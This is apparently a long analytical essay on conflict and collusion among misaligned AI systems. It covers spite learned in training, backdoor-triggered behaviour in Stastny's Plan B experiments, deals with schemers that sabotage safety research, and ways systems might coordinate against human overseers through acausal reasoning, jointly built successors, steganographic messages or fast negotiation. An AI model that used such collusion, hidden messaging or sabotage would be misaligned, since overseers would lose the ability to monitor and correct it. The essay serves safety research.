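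Macé and colleagues admit that it seems difficult to steer a misaligned system's behaviour in conflict. They are more hopeful about coarse changes, such as removing a desire to harm others, than about fine ones, such as teaching the system to be careful about commitments. A superintelligent system may work out how to bargain far better than people could teach it, but it would not have the same reason to change its preferences. If it enjoys its rivals' losses, for example, giving up that enjoyment would make things worse by its present standards. For this reason, they expect a system's preferences to last longer than other aspects of its behaviour.

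The third post illustrates the idea with SmartVault, an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond and reports to its overseers. Suppose developers train two SmartVaults in a shared environment and repeatedly keep whichever gets more reward. The first can do its job and earn 8 points while the second earns 9, or it can give up 2 of its points to sabotage the second, which leaves the first with 6 and the second with 5. If developers reward each system for its own score, sabotage is a mistake because 8 is more than 6. But if only the higher scorer survives, the first system has to sabotage the second to survive.

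This pressure exists whatever the two systems come to want. If their rewards are *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, choosing the winner favours a first system that makes *r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub> large. That system may learn to care about some goal *f*<sub>1</sub> that correlated with its reward in training, such as making the cameras show a diamond, instead of reward itself. It may also learn to reduce *f*<sub>2</sub>, which correlated with its rival's reward. Developers may not know what *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> will be, but they know that the minus sign comes from how they choose the winner, and they can remove it by scoring the systems separately.

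Clifton and colleagues compare this to human evolution. An observer might not have been able to predict exactly what people would value, but could have predicted that they would sometimes want to help or harm one another.

The argument applies only before a system starts playing the training game, which means behaving well because it knows it is being trained and wants to protect its existing goals. After that, a change in the scoring might affect its behaviour without affecting its goals. The argument also requires the system to generalise from harming one rival to harming others. Clifton and colleagues think this is more likely if the system has trained in several competitive environments, because "find out what the other one wants and prevent it" is a simpler rule than a separate goal of harming the rival in each environment.

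### How training may select for spite

Macé and colleagues' definition of spite includes desires to frustrate others that arise only under some conditions, so it covers vengefulness and hatred of a particular group as well as a general wish to harm others. An agent that punishes cheats only to deter them isn't spiteful, although it may behave just like one that is. One could distinguish them by checking whether the agent still punishes a stranger it will never meet again when nobody else is watching. The definition is informal, and Macé and colleagues say researchers still need good tests for spite.

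They describe two dangers. A spiteful system may harm others simply because it values doing so, and it is also less willing to make peace. To see why, recall the two evenly matched systems that contest 100 units and can each expect 30 from war. Now suppose each system subtracts half of its rival's holdings from its own. War is then worth 30 − 15 = 15 to each, and a share of *x* is worth

*x* − 0.5 × (100 − *x*).

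This exceeds 15 only if *x* is greater than about 43.3. The range of acceptable deals shrinks from 40 units to about 13. If each system subtracts all of its rival's holdings, there is no split that both prefer to war.

Spite doesn't always cause suffering. A system that spites a paperclip maker may just destroy paperclips. The danger is much greater if the target can suffer or cares about beings that can.

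Spite can arise from rewarding the higher scorer, but also because it can help an agent in bargaining. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one driver would enjoy hurting the other enough to accept a crash, and the other knows this, the other does best to swerve. So training on such games may favour spite. But spite gives this advantage only if others can see it, and Macé and colleagues cite game-theoretic work in which selection doesn't favour such preferences when they are hidden.

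AI systems that learn from human examples could also learn spite. In economic experiments, people take revenge even on partners they know they won't meet again. Vengefulness could also arise because training never penalises it. Suppose several agents learn to cooperate because each would forever punish anyone who cheats. Since nobody cheats, nobody carries out the punishment, and training can't correct its harshness. The agents may punish far too severely if someone does cheat after training.

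Macé and colleagues propose scoring agents on their own results, replacing zero-sum games (where one side's gain is always the other's loss) with tasks that teach the same skills, and filtering vengeful behaviour out of the human examples. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* discusses a similar choice about scoring in tournaments where people submit strategies that all play against one another.

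These changes carry some risk. Developers want their systems to be able to punish cheating, and may not know how to remove spite without also removing this ability. An aligned system that seems less spiteful may also get worse deals from misaligned rivals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since rivals may not know how spiteful the system is or may have already made their commitments. They think reducing spite is "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative", but aren't confident that it can be done in misaligned systems.

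Much depends on how training forms goals. If habits a system picks up early become its final goals, developers would have to predict both the habits and the resulting goals. If the details of early training matter little, the system's goals depend on what the training objective rewards and which solutions are easiest to learn. A less competitive objective could help in that case too, unless the easiest solution is a system that only pretends to share the objective.

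### The Plan B experiments

There is little experimental evidence on whether developers can make a misaligned system less harmful without aligning it. In *Plan B*, a talk about his work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, Stastny (2025) described an attempt to test this with language models. He aimed to change how a model misbehaves in situations that its safety training doesn't cover.

In his first experiment, he trained GPT-3.5 to reply "MEOW MEOW MEOW" whenever a certain trigger appeared. He then trained it to answer ordinary requests in lower case, without ever showing it the trigger. In some versions, this removed the hidden behaviour. But when the model had learned to reason in writing before it answered, the behaviour survived but changed. About half the time, the model now meowed in lower case, which it had never done before.

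The main experiments used three larger or newer open models, Llama-3 8B, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5 32B. Stastny gave each a hidden flaw, so that it normally refused harmful requests but answered them usefully when a trigger was present. He then gave the models safety training that never included the trigger. The standard version taught them to prefer refusing a harmful request to answering it. The Plan B version also taught them to prefer a useless answer to a useful one, with refusal preferred to both. It included harmless requests too, to keep the models helpful on other tasks.

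After the standard training, the models' answers to triggered requests were about as harmful as before. After Plan B, the most harmful answers were much rarer. The models mostly still tried to answer when the trigger was present, but the answers were no longer much use. Their scores on two general tests of ability and helpfulness didn't fall much. However, they refused harmful requests somewhat less often overall, although they almost never gave useful answers when they complied.

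Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggested checking whether any unusual training would disrupt the hidden behaviour, whatever it taught. So Stastny's team ran a version in which the second-best response was a refusal in German instead of a useless answer. This version worked better than the standard training. Stastny thinks this is partly because training a model to produce unlikely text changes it in many ways at once. When the team used more natural refusals, Plan B did better than the German version.

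The results are encouraging, but the experiment was very different from conflict between misaligned systems. Stastny planted the flaw himself, and a model that answers badly when it sees a trigger isn't pursuing a long-term goal. An automated judge rated the answers. He didn't compare Plan B with standard methods for removing such triggers, or test whether its effect would survive if someone put the flaw back. He expected that repeating the cycle many times would make a model resistant. He also didn't test spite, though he suggested trying to reduce it in models that interact with one another. He said the paper would be published soon, but it doesn't seem to have appeared, and there is no known replication.

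The nearest later work is *Training with Honeypots* (2026), in which Pandey, Jin and colleagues studied attacks that trick language models into answering harmful requests. They wrote responses that automated judges often flag as harmful but that have little practical value, and used them in safety training. They report that this way of changing how models fail can reduce both how often harmful failures happen and how much damage they could do. This supports the general idea that a model's failures can become less harmful, but these models are under attack from users and have no misaligned goals of their own to protect.

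### If developers can steer a system, why not align it?

In his talk, Stastny discussed the objection that someone who can remove spite from a misaligned system might also be able to fix its other goals. One person he knew took the Plan B results as a sign that more ambitious alignment work could succeed, and Stastny had some sympathy with that reading.

But he also gave reasons why partial steering might work when full alignment doesn't. Suppose a system behaves well in training only so that it can pursue some other goal later. It would behave equally well whether that goal was to make paperclips or to make paperclips and harm others. Training that can't remove the paperclip goal might still steer the system away from wanting to harm others. The system may also use some of the same internal machinery to behave well in training and to plan what it does afterwards, so training one could change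 the other. And if hiding its goals takes a lot of effort or is risky, it might lie about only some of them and leave the others open to correction.

Finnveden adds that some traits may be harder to produce than others. Human values are so complex that he doesn't expect training to produce them without a highly targeted search. Corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct or shut down the system, might also be an unnatural trait that is hard to obtain. Even if both are hard to produce, a system without spite might not be, and such systems could be fairly common under some kinds of training. Developers could train several models, test them all and use the least spiteful. Finnveden calls this a "hail-mary effort", because the models might work out what the tests were for and fake the results.

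These replies show that developers might be able to steer a system partway without being able to align it, but not that the steering would last. If a system can behave well in training with or without spite, later training could bring the spite back as easily as earlier training removed it. Finnveden also warns that fine-tuning may produce a shallow fix that works only in situations like those developers can test, and nobody can test a system in a world it already controls. Avoiding rewarding sabotage in the first place is easier, because developers only need to notice when their scoring rewards it.

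## What humans could gain from rivalry between stronger systems

While people still hold power stations, factories or legal authority, misaligned systems may be less dangerous to them if the systems compete with each other than if they unite or one of them rules. In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) compared a world ruled by one superhuman AI system with one in which several compete and none can destroy or control the others. Wu concluded that competition is better for people whether the systems are hostile, friendly or somewhere in between. Hostile systems may obstruct each other. Even a friendly system might misunderstand what people want and, for example, keep them happy with drugs, but other systems could stop it.

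However, Wu assumes that the competition is stable and doesn't weigh the harm that wars between the systems would do to bystanders or the chance that the systems make an exclusive pact. The case for rivalry also combines several benefits that depend on different conditions. Rivals might bid for human support, put off attacking people, or inform on one another, and one of them might turn out to be an ally.

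### Bidding for human support

Suppose systems A and B would each have a 50% chance of winning a war over 100 units of resources, and they divide the units in proportion to those odds instead of fighting. People run power plants that both systems could use, and their help would raise the chance of winning by ten percentage points for whichever system gets it. If only A can make deals with people, their help is worth 10 units to A, because it raises A's share from 50 to 60.

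If B can bid too, A has more to lose, because B will get the help if A doesn't, and A's share will then fall to 40. Each system therefore ends up with 20 more units, before paying, if it wins the bidding than if it loses, and two equal bidders should push the price close to 20. At a price of 20, the winner keeps 60 − 20 = 40 units, the loser also has 40, and people get 20.

Each system ends up 10 units worse off than if neither had dealt with people. Both would therefore gain from an agreement not to bid, and people do best when the systems can't enforce one. People must also be able to withhold their help, because A has no reason to pay if it can seize the plants and run them itself. Finally, people need some unity, because if two countries each own enough plants to give a system the advantage, the systems can get them to undercut each other.

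Selling support to one side could also provoke the other to attack. If A wins the bidding, B can restore its share to 50 by wrecking the plants. B would gain 10 units by doing this, so it would attack whenever the attack would use up fewer than 10.

### Putting off an attack

Wu suggests that a hostile system might deal with its rivals before turning on people, which would give people time to recover and quietly build strength. A system might even protect people from a rival if it thought the rival would gain more from human extinction than it would.

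Rivalry protects people best when the systems are closely matched and attacking people takes substantial effort. Suppose system A could take 10 units of resources from people, but the attack would tie up forces it needs against system B and lower its odds of winning a war for 100 units by 15 percentage points. A's expected loss would be 15 units, more than it would gain from the attack. If the attack lowered its odds by only five points, the expected loss would be 5 units, and A would go ahead.

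Rivalry can also make an attack come sooner. If system A expects system B to seize the power plants next month, A has a reason to seize them first. Even when rivalry delays an attack, the benefit depends on what people can do with the extra time. A year might be enough to move essential services off networks that the systems control, but it would help little if the systems grew stronger much faster than human defences did.

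### Informing on a rival

A system that plots against people also has to hide the plot from its rivals. If system A finds out that its rival B has copied itself onto stolen computers, A can tell people, who may shut B down or cut off its power. A doesn't have to care about people to do this, because it benefits from having one fewer rival.

A can warn people about B only if it can see what B is doing, and the warning helps only if people are still strong enough to act on it. A also has less reason to warn them if both systems have something to hide. If each can prove that the other has stolen computers, each can threaten to talk if the other does, and both may stay silent. People could break this silence by promising not to punish whichever system speaks first, but only if the systems believed the promise.

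### One ally among many

In their draft *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether humanity is safer with one superintelligent system or many. They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. If a large population of systems survives, about 10% will be aligned and can advocate for people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the second outcome.

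The thought experiment leaves the expected share of aligned systems at 10% in both cases. Having many systems only makes an extreme result less likely. With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%.

If one aligned system is enough to save people, ten systems are much safer than one. But if people need a majority of the ten to be aligned, the chance of getting it is less than one in 6,000, and a single system with a 10% chance of being aligned is far better. The value of having more systems therefore depends heavily on what an aligned minority could protect. It might well secure human survival, which could take few resources, but it would have much more trouble giving people a decisive say over the future.

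The calculation also assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. Developers who use similar methods and data may make the same mistakes. If all ten systems are aligned or misaligned together, the chance of having an ally is still 10%. Partly aligned systems could also help, though they may give rivals a reason to take people hostage.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that people might have influence even when most of the systems are misaligned, much as small states do within coalitions. They accept that people could become civilian casualties in long wars between AI systems, and say that if such wars are likely enough, a single system might be safer.

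Most of their draft asks whether several systems would survive in the first place. In their basic model, the first system to become powerful enough attacks everyone who could rival it, and the second survives only if it has prepared its defences in time. If *L* is how far the second system lags behind, *T*<sub>A</sub> the time needed to prepare an attack, and *T*<sub>D</sub> the time needed to prepare a defence, the first system wins outright when

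*T*<sub>A</sub> < *L* + *T*<sub>D</sub>.

If the second system is 15 days behind the first and needs 3 days to build a defence, it is ready after 18 days and survives an attack that takes 30. If it is 60 days behind and the attack takes 6, the attack finishes before it can defend itself. The time each system takes to become powerful doesn't affect the result, because the model assumes it is the same for both.

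Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that preparing an attack would probably take less time than preparing a defence, and less time than the lag between the systems. In their model, either condition is enough to produce a single winner. So although they think several systems would be safer, they give reasons to expect only one. In that case, people would have little time to benefit from a rivalry.

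### The three-person duel

The truel, a duel between three people, is a standard game theory model of how a weak party can profit from a fight between stronger ones. According to *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel*, it began as a brain teaser, and Shubik later used it to argue that a weak country can benefit by getting in the middle of a conflict between two stronger ones.

In *Quantum two and three person duels*, Flitney and Abbott work through a classic three-person duel before turning to quantum games. Shooter A hits one shot in three, B hits two in three, and C never misses. They fire in that order until only one is left. Each shooter may aim at either opponent or fire into the air.

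The solution starts with the duels that follow the first death. If A and B are left and A fires first, A wins immediately with probability 1/3. Both miss with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, which restarts the duel. A's chance of winning, *p*, therefore satisfies *p* = 1/3 + (2/9)*p*, so *p* = 3/7. If B fires first, B has to miss before A gets a turn, so A's chance is 1/3 × 3/7 = 1/7. Against C, A gets one shot if it fires first and none otherwise.

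Now suppose all three are alive and A fires into the air. B fires at C, because C would otherwise kill B. If B hits, A gets the first shot in a duel with B. If B misses, C kills B, its more dangerous opponent, and A gets one shot at C. A's chance of survival is

2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63.

B survives with probability 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63, and C with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63, so A has the best chance despite being the worst shot, and C has the worst chance despite being a perfect shot. A would lower its chance by aiming at either opponent. If A hits B, C kills A, and if A hits C, B gets the first shot in the duel that follows. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who explained that a player who passes gives an opponent concerned with its own survival no reason to shoot back.

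This changes if B and C can commit to killing A before they fight each other. Firing into the air no longer helps A, because B and C will both fire at A and C never misses. A's best option is to fire at C. It has a 1/3 chance of hitting, and if it does, a 1/7 chance of surviving the duel that follows, in which B fires first. Its overall chance of survival is therefore 1/3 × 1/7 = 1/21.

If A misses C, B fires at A. If B hits, C kills B. If B misses, C kills A and B gets one shot at C. Adding up the possibilities gives B

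1/3 × 6/7 + 2/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 82/189

and leaves C with 14/27.

| What happens | A survives | B survives | C survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pact, A fires first at B | 50/189 (26%) | 48/189 (25%) | 91/189 (48%) |
| No pact, A fires first at C | 59/189 (31%) | 102/189 (54%) | 28/189 (15%) |
| No pact, A fires first into the air | 25/63 (40%) | 24/63 (38%) | 14/63 (22%) |
| Binding pact, A fires first at C | 1/21 (5%) | 82/189 (43%) | 14/27 (52%) |

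B and C both do better under the pact than when A fires into the air. But if the pact isn't binding, B will break it. Suppose A has missed, all three are alive, and B can trust C to keep its promise. If B fires at A as promised, it survives only if it misses A and then hits C, a chance of 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. Firing at C raises that chance to 8/21. B would do better still by firing into the air and letting C kill A, because B would then have the first shot at C and a 2/3 chance of surviving.

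C has a reason to cheat too, because it has a 2/3 chance of surviving the next shot if it kills B and faces A, but only a 1/3 chance if it kills A and faces B. Between the last two rows of the table, the chance of survival for A, the weakest player, falls from about 40% to about 5%. Nobody's aim has changed, but A's stronger opponents have become able to commit. Tools that help AI systems keep their promises to each other could reduce people's chances of survival in the same way.

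Commitment doesn't always hurt the weakest, though. *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) analyses games between three perfect shots who want first to survive and second to have as few surviving opponents as possible. If all three fire at the same time over several rounds and can't enforce agreements, nobody survives. If they can enforce agreements, all three can safely hold their fire, because no player or pair can guarantee itself a better result by breaking away.

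But when the three players take turns and there is only one round, the only stable agreement spares the first shooter and the opponent it prefers, and the third player dies. Binding promises can therefore support either a settlement that includes all three or a pact between two that excludes the third.

Strong players may also be able to avoid fighting each other without binding promises. *Survival of the strongest* describes a game in which both stronger players act before the weakest and everyone gets nothing if all three pass in a row. The strong players can both pass as long as neither attacks the other, which forces the weakest to shoot at one of them. The strongest player then has the best chance of survival. In another equilibrium, the two strong players shoot at each other, so the weakest can't tell from the rules alone which will happen.

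The outcome also depends on how weak the weakest player is. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral give an example in which a random draw decides who fires next and the players hit with probabilities of 100%, 80% and 50%. Their chances of survival are 29%, 35% and 36%, again the reverse of their skill. However, across all the combinations of skill that Amengual and Toral examined for this version, the best shot most often has the highest chance of survival.

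If A in the original game hit only one shot in a hundred, firing into the air would still be its best choice, but it would survive only about 1.3% of the time. B and C would fight each other first, and the winner would almost certainly kill A. People facing much more capable systems might be closer to this case than to the original, where A hits a third of its shots. If so, people would need to use the fight between the systems to gain strength or win terms that still hold after it ends.

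### Deals with misaligned systems

People could try to get such terms by making deals with the systems. *Making deals with early schemers*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, focuses on systems that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. In its hypothetical example, a misaligned system in March 2028 expects a takeover attempt to fail, so it sabotages safety research instead, and nobody notices. That December, the company deploys a more capable successor, which eventually takes over.

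The developers might have avoided this by paying the first system to cooperate. In Redwood Research's proposal, a foundation would hold money for the system and spend it on whatever the system wanted, within limits that prevent harm. In return, the system would stop its sabotage, show how it had been deceiving people, and report security weaknesses and any secret signals it used to collude. The foundation would keep most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept the deal.

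An early AI system might accept a deal with humans because its alternatives are poor. Newer models will soon replace it, and they may not share its goals. A successor that took over could reward it for its help, but the two can't agree on terms before the successor exists, whereas humans can already negotiate with it openly.

A system's chance of taking over determines the least that people must offer it not to try. Suppose an early system has a 1% chance of gaining 100 units by taking over, and values every unit equally. If it thinks people are only 50% likely to deliver what they promise, it would still prefer an offer of 5 units, which has an expected value of 2.5 units, compared with 1 for the attempt. A later system with a 40% chance of success and the same level of trust would need an offer of more than 80 units. Redwood Research points out that making an implausibly high offer may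 make people less believable.

A system with modest goals is much easier to satisfy. Suppose 5 units would fully meet its goals, a takeover would have a 40% chance of securing them, and the system estimates a 50% chance that people would keep a promise to provide them. It should accept the promise. But even this small deal would fail if the system put that chance below 40%.

Distrust is a serious problem for deals with AI systems, because people often lie to them. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, which draws on interviews with researchers, explains that companies test their models in simulations without telling them, so a model offered a deal might suspect another test. It also reports a proposal that companies adopt honesty policies, marking real offers with a credible label and compensating models they had deceived for safety tests. Redwood Research suggests paying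 a system immediately when it can immediately show that its behaviour has improved. It also proposes a foundation whose human trustees would represent AI systems, which can't make contracts in their own name.

People can ask for more in return for their help when rival AI systems compete for it, and can give less for something that several systems could provide. Suppose a warning about a planned takeover is worth 30 units to people, and a system that gives the warning loses an expected gain of 4 units from the takeover. If only one system could give the warning, it could hold out for almost 30 units. If two could, either would do better to accept 5 units than to let the other speak first, so competition pushes the amount people have to give towards 4.

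Redwood Research argues that the maximum people should be willing to pay one AI depends on whether they could make a deal with another. The systems would therefore benefit from agreeing to keep quiet, but each would have to trust the others not to sell the secret.

Nobody has tested such deals with a powerful misaligned system. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads work on model welfare at the AI company Anthropic, gave the language model Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks it didn't want to do. They sometimes also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objections to Fish. The experiment shows that a model will accept an offer and that people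 can keep their side of it, but not that payment makes a difference.

Payment could also backfire. If a model learns that developers will pay $5,000 for evidence of each past plot, it has a reason to start plotting and keep the evidence. Peter Salib, a law professor, told Transformer that a system that reveals its misalignment invites its developers to modify it or keep it out of use. The payment would have to make up for that. It is also unclear whether a deal with one running copy of a model would bind the other copies.

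### When human help is no longer useful

People can charge for their help only while systems need it. Wu expects that hostile systems would at first find people useful, perhaps as slaves, and later stop needing them. Once machines can build chips, repair power plants and guard data centres, people have much less help to sell. In the bidding example, if human help raised a system's odds by one percentage point instead of ten, the most either system would pay for it would fall from 20 units to 2.

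Promises that people have already obtained would also become less secure. A may intend to leave people 20 units in return for running its power plants, but once it can run the plants itself, people can do little if it takes the units back. The same commitment problem makes a declining system attack a growing one, but people may be too weak to attack.

This gives people a reason to bargain early and to ask for benefits they can use at once. For example, A could help people secure their water supply and communications before they help it against B. People might also ask for guarantees that B or some other system would enforce, but these work only while the enforcer remains strong and has a reason to care whether A breaks its word.

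Some human assets may keep their value longer than human labour does. Physical control of chip factories or the ability to shut off electricity could still matter when nobody needs human engineers, as long as the systems can't easily take them. Each asset would lose value at an uncertain rate, and people may overestimate how long theirs will last.

### Which system is telling the truth?

An AI system's warning about a rival helps people only if they can tell whether it is true. A system gains from shutting down its rival whether or not the rival has done anything wrong, so it may accuse the rival either way. People then learn nothing from the accusation itself and need evidence that is easier to produce when the accusation is true.

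Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that B is planning an attack. If it is, A can produce convincing evidence 60% of the time. If it isn't, A can forge equally convincing evidence 10% of the time. When A produces such evidence, the chance that B is guilty rises to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%.

But if A becomes good enough at forgery to succeed 60% of the time against an innocent rival too, the evidence gives people no reason to move from their initial 20%. Greater capability may also help A find real evidence, but once checking it takes more skill than people have, they again have to choose whom to trust.

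People could still check some evidence easily. If system A reveals where system B has hidden a copy of itself, people can look there, though they would still have to rule out that A planted it. Accusations about motives, or about subtle flaws in a technical design, would be much harder to judge. B can also accuse A, and both accusations may be true.

An AI system can be dangerous even if its accusation against another system is true. If system A proves that system B is planning an attack and people shut B down, A no longer has to compete with B for human support, and B can no longer expose A. Shutting B down may therefore make it easier for A to take over, unless people have a third system or enough strength of their own to keep A in check.

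## Whether a peace between the systems would include humans

Rival AI systems can compete for human help, inform on one another and restrain one another, but only until they agree to stop. Some AI safety researchers expect them to reach an agreement early and exclude people from it. On this view, two systems with conflicting goals would both prefer such an agreement to a conflict that benefits people, and they would be far better at making the agreement than people would be at preventing it.

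The systems might reach agreement by reasoning so similarly that they don't need to talk, by inspecting each other's code and building a joint successor, or by talking to each other faster than people can talk to them. These routes rest on different assumptions, so one could work even if the others fail.

### Agreement without talking

Suppose people keep systems A and B apart and offer each a reward for informing on the other. If both stay silent, they can later take over together, which is worth 50 units to each. If only one informs, it gets 60 and the other gets nothing. If both inform, each gets 10. Whatever B does, A gets 10 more by informing. The same is true of B, so both should inform, and the plot fails.

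But if A and B reason in exactly the same way, they will make the same choice. A then gets either 50, if both stay silent, or 10, if both inform, so it should stay silent. The match doesn't have to be perfect. If *r* is the probability that B makes the same choice as A, silence is worth 50*r* to A and informing is worth

10*r* + 60(1 − *r*).

Silence is better whenever *r* is above 60%.

The two systems may reach this agreement without communicating, because each can predict what the other will do. People can't predict what either system will do, so they have no part in the agreement, even if neither system is hostile to them.

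The argument assumes that AI systems become more alike as they get better at reasoning. They may well come to hold similar beliefs, since they are reasoning about the same world, but the best action also depends on an agent's goals and position. If system A is stronger and expects 70 units from a takeover while system B expects 30, the two face different choices, so one system's silence is less clearly evidence that the other will stay silent.

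A must also treat its own choice as evidence of B's, and philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. An agent that considers only what its choice causes will inform no matter how similar B is to it, because its silence can't make B stay silent. It is unclear which kind of agent training tends to produce.

### Agreement through inspection

A value handshake, in which two systems jointly build a successor to carry out their treaty, would give them a firmer basis for peace than predictions of each other's behavior. If system A has 60% of their combined strength and system B has 40%, the successor could weight A's goals at 0.6 and B's at 0.4. Once both had handed everything they owned to the successor, neither would need to trust the other.

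To make peace by building a shared successor, each system must be able to describe its goals precisely enough to build them into another system, and to check that the finished successor has the goals they agreed on. In effect, the systems must have solved the alignment problem for themselves. People, by assumption, have not, so they can't take part in the same way. One of the systems could teach them how, but it would then have to share the resources with another party. People would also have trouble telling a real solution from a fake one.

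This explains why people couldn't be full partners, but not why they would get nothing. An instruction to leave certain farmland and power plants alone is much simpler than a complete description of human values, and A and B could include it in the successor if they had a reason to. But they may have no reason to if the successor would be just as strong without human help.

Timing is also a problem for the systems. If people are supervising them closely, they can't build the successor until they have defeated people. B then has to trust A not to turn on it once people are defeated, and not to sabotage the successor while they build it. A handshake secures how the systems divide what they win, but they still need another reason to trust each other during the takeover.

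### Agreement through faster talks

According to the argument from communication, deals tend to favour whoever can negotiate most often and most precisely. This argument makes the weakest assumptions, and its supporters think it is enough even if AI systems never reason alike or read each other's code.

In the earlier bidding example, A and B each end up with 40 units if they compete for human help and 50 if they agree not to. Suppose people meet each system once a day, while the two systems exchange a thousand messages between meetings. Even if neither system is hostile to people, by the time people return with a better offer, A and B may have compared the previous ones, agreed not to bid and decided how to punish cheating. A may even reveal the human offer to B by using it to win a concession on something else.

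Supervised systems might also use steganography, hiding messages in ordinary text, for example in slightly unusual word choices. People could reward a system for exposing these messages, but the first message it decodes might contain a good argument for joining the plot instead of reporting it.

Supporters of this argument cite oligarchs who fear one another but still exploit a population together. They also cite rival colonial powers, although these powers fought each other and took local allies.

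Fast communication helps more when the obstacle to a deal is misunderstanding than when it is distrust. In the earlier example of a power shift, B could promise A 45 units a thousand times a day and A would still have no reason to believe it. Frequent contact can keep a deal going when the parties can punish cheating quickly and each would lose more later than it could gain by cheating now. An agreement not to bid for human help fits these conditions quite well, but a joint takeover doesn't, because a system that betrays its partner at the right moment may never be punished. Faster communication alone therefore makes everyday collusion more plausible than a joint takeover.

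### Why not an alliance with people?

If one AI system wants paperclips and another wants staples, the first has no more in common with the second than with humans. Of the three possible two-party alliances among them, two include humans. Critics of the argument that AI systems would form a pact excluding humans say it assumes, without giving a reason, that the natural division is between AI systems and humans.

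Defenders reply that cooperation doesn't depend on similar goals. Suppose people will shut both systems down unless the systems act together. If A and B defeat people and toss a coin for all 100 units, each can expect 50, which is much better than nothing. A would be indifferent only if it disliked B's victory as much as it valued its own, so that the coin toss was worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0.

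This would take almost exactly opposed goals, and training is unlikely to produce those by accident.

The reply is correct, but it applies equally to an alliance with people. If A could join people in shutting B down and would then receive 60 units, A would prefer that to the coin toss. So the defenders must also claim that people can't join such a deal because they can't tell what an AI system will do. The defenders add that if people could tell, they wouldn't need a rivalry, because they could negotiate with one system or build one they knew would cooperate.

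People make deals with governments and companies whose internal reasoning they can't follow, because they can inspect deliveries, hold deposits and go to court. Similarly, they could check whether system A had given them the location of system B's hidden copies without understanding A's mind. But they couldn't check whether A would still honour the deal after B was gone, so a quick exchange between people and one of the systems is much more plausible than a lasting alliance.

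People would have better prospects if some of the systems were partly aligned. For example, one system might want to preserve people but remove their capacity for pleasure, while another might want to preserve them and greatly increase it. The obvious compromise is to preserve people and leave their capacity for pleasure unchanged. If the systems' errors differ in this way, human interests may be what they can most easily agree on, and a coalition of them may treat people better than any member would alone. Systems with no goals concerning people might form an opposing coalition, but only out of convenience.

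Supporters of this idea cite the Second World War, in which they say democracies formed the stronger alliance because their governments were closer to their own citizens and so to each other. But the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy, did much of the fighting against Germany, and modern democracies also cooperate with autocracies when they expect to gain from it. A coalition of AI systems that cared a little about people might likewise keep them alive on a small share of the resources and decide everything else without them.

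Competition might also weaken such a coalition over time. Suppose a wholly selfish system grows by 10% a year, while a partly aligned one grows by 9.5% because it devotes some resources to people. If they started at the same size, the partly aligned system would be about 63% as large as the selfish one after 100 years. A binding peace could remove this disadvantage by making every system devote the same share of its resources to people. In that case, people would benefit from the systems' ability to make and enforce agreements.

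### Could twenty systems keep a secret?

Developers could try to prevent a pact that excludes humans by having many AI systems check one another. Some would propose solutions to a problem and others would look for errors or deception. Suppose a system that exposes a plot gets 10 units whatever the others do. The plot is worth 50 units to each member if it succeeds, but it fails if anyone informs. A system then does better by staying silent only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that all the others will stay silent.

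With two systems, A needs to be only 20% sure of B, but if there are twenty and their choices are independent, each needs to be about 92% sure of every one of the other nineteen, because 0.92<sup>19</sup> is roughly 20%.

Developers could make this confidence harder to reach. They could train the systems differently from one another, give them opposing tasks and limit communication between them. A system that answers one question and then loses all memory of it can't build a relationship with a fellow plotter. Without a shared clock, the systems would have trouble acting at the same moment. Many of these measures make sense anyway, since independent critics tend to catch more mistakes. But they help much less if a plot needs only three of the twenty systems, because the other seventeen may never learn of it.

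The case for such designs requires only that some arrangements of AI systems prevent collusion, so examples of arrangements that fail don't refute it.

Those who doubt it reply that twenty silent systems get 50 units each, while twenty informers get only 10 each. The systems can see this too, and if they are much more intelligent than people, they may find a way to get the result they all prefer. For example, each could simulate the systems the others might be and stay silent if enough of them would do the same. It is difficult to be 92% sure that a stranger will stay silent, but it might be easy for systems that understand one another's reasoning.

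The doubters accept that people could probably keep fairly weak systems from cooperating. They ask what people would do with those systems before someone less careful built stronger ones, perhaps only months later. One answer is to have the weaker systems design and test defences, and to put these in place while people still control most of the world's resources, so that a later plot could do less damage. Whether this would work depends on how much time people have and how useful a system can be while still weak enough to control.

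Using AI systems as guards also creates a risk. A system that looks for deception has to be good at reasoning about deception and other minds. If it joined a plot, those skills would make it more dangerous than a system that knew only about engineering.

### Copies and near-copies

A plan to exploit rivalry fails from the start if the systems want the same thing, which could easily happen. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so a developer that has trained one can run many copies. Other organisations may pay to use that model instead of training their own. Those that do train their own may follow a method that has already worked, since a failed attempt would be expensive. AI systems that help to build their successors may also pass on their goals, accidentally or deliberately.

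Even separately trained systems might share a misaligned goal. Training may favour simple substitutes for what developers want, such as raising a score. If it tends to favour the same substitute each time, the systems will end up with very similar goals, though these will look strange to us.

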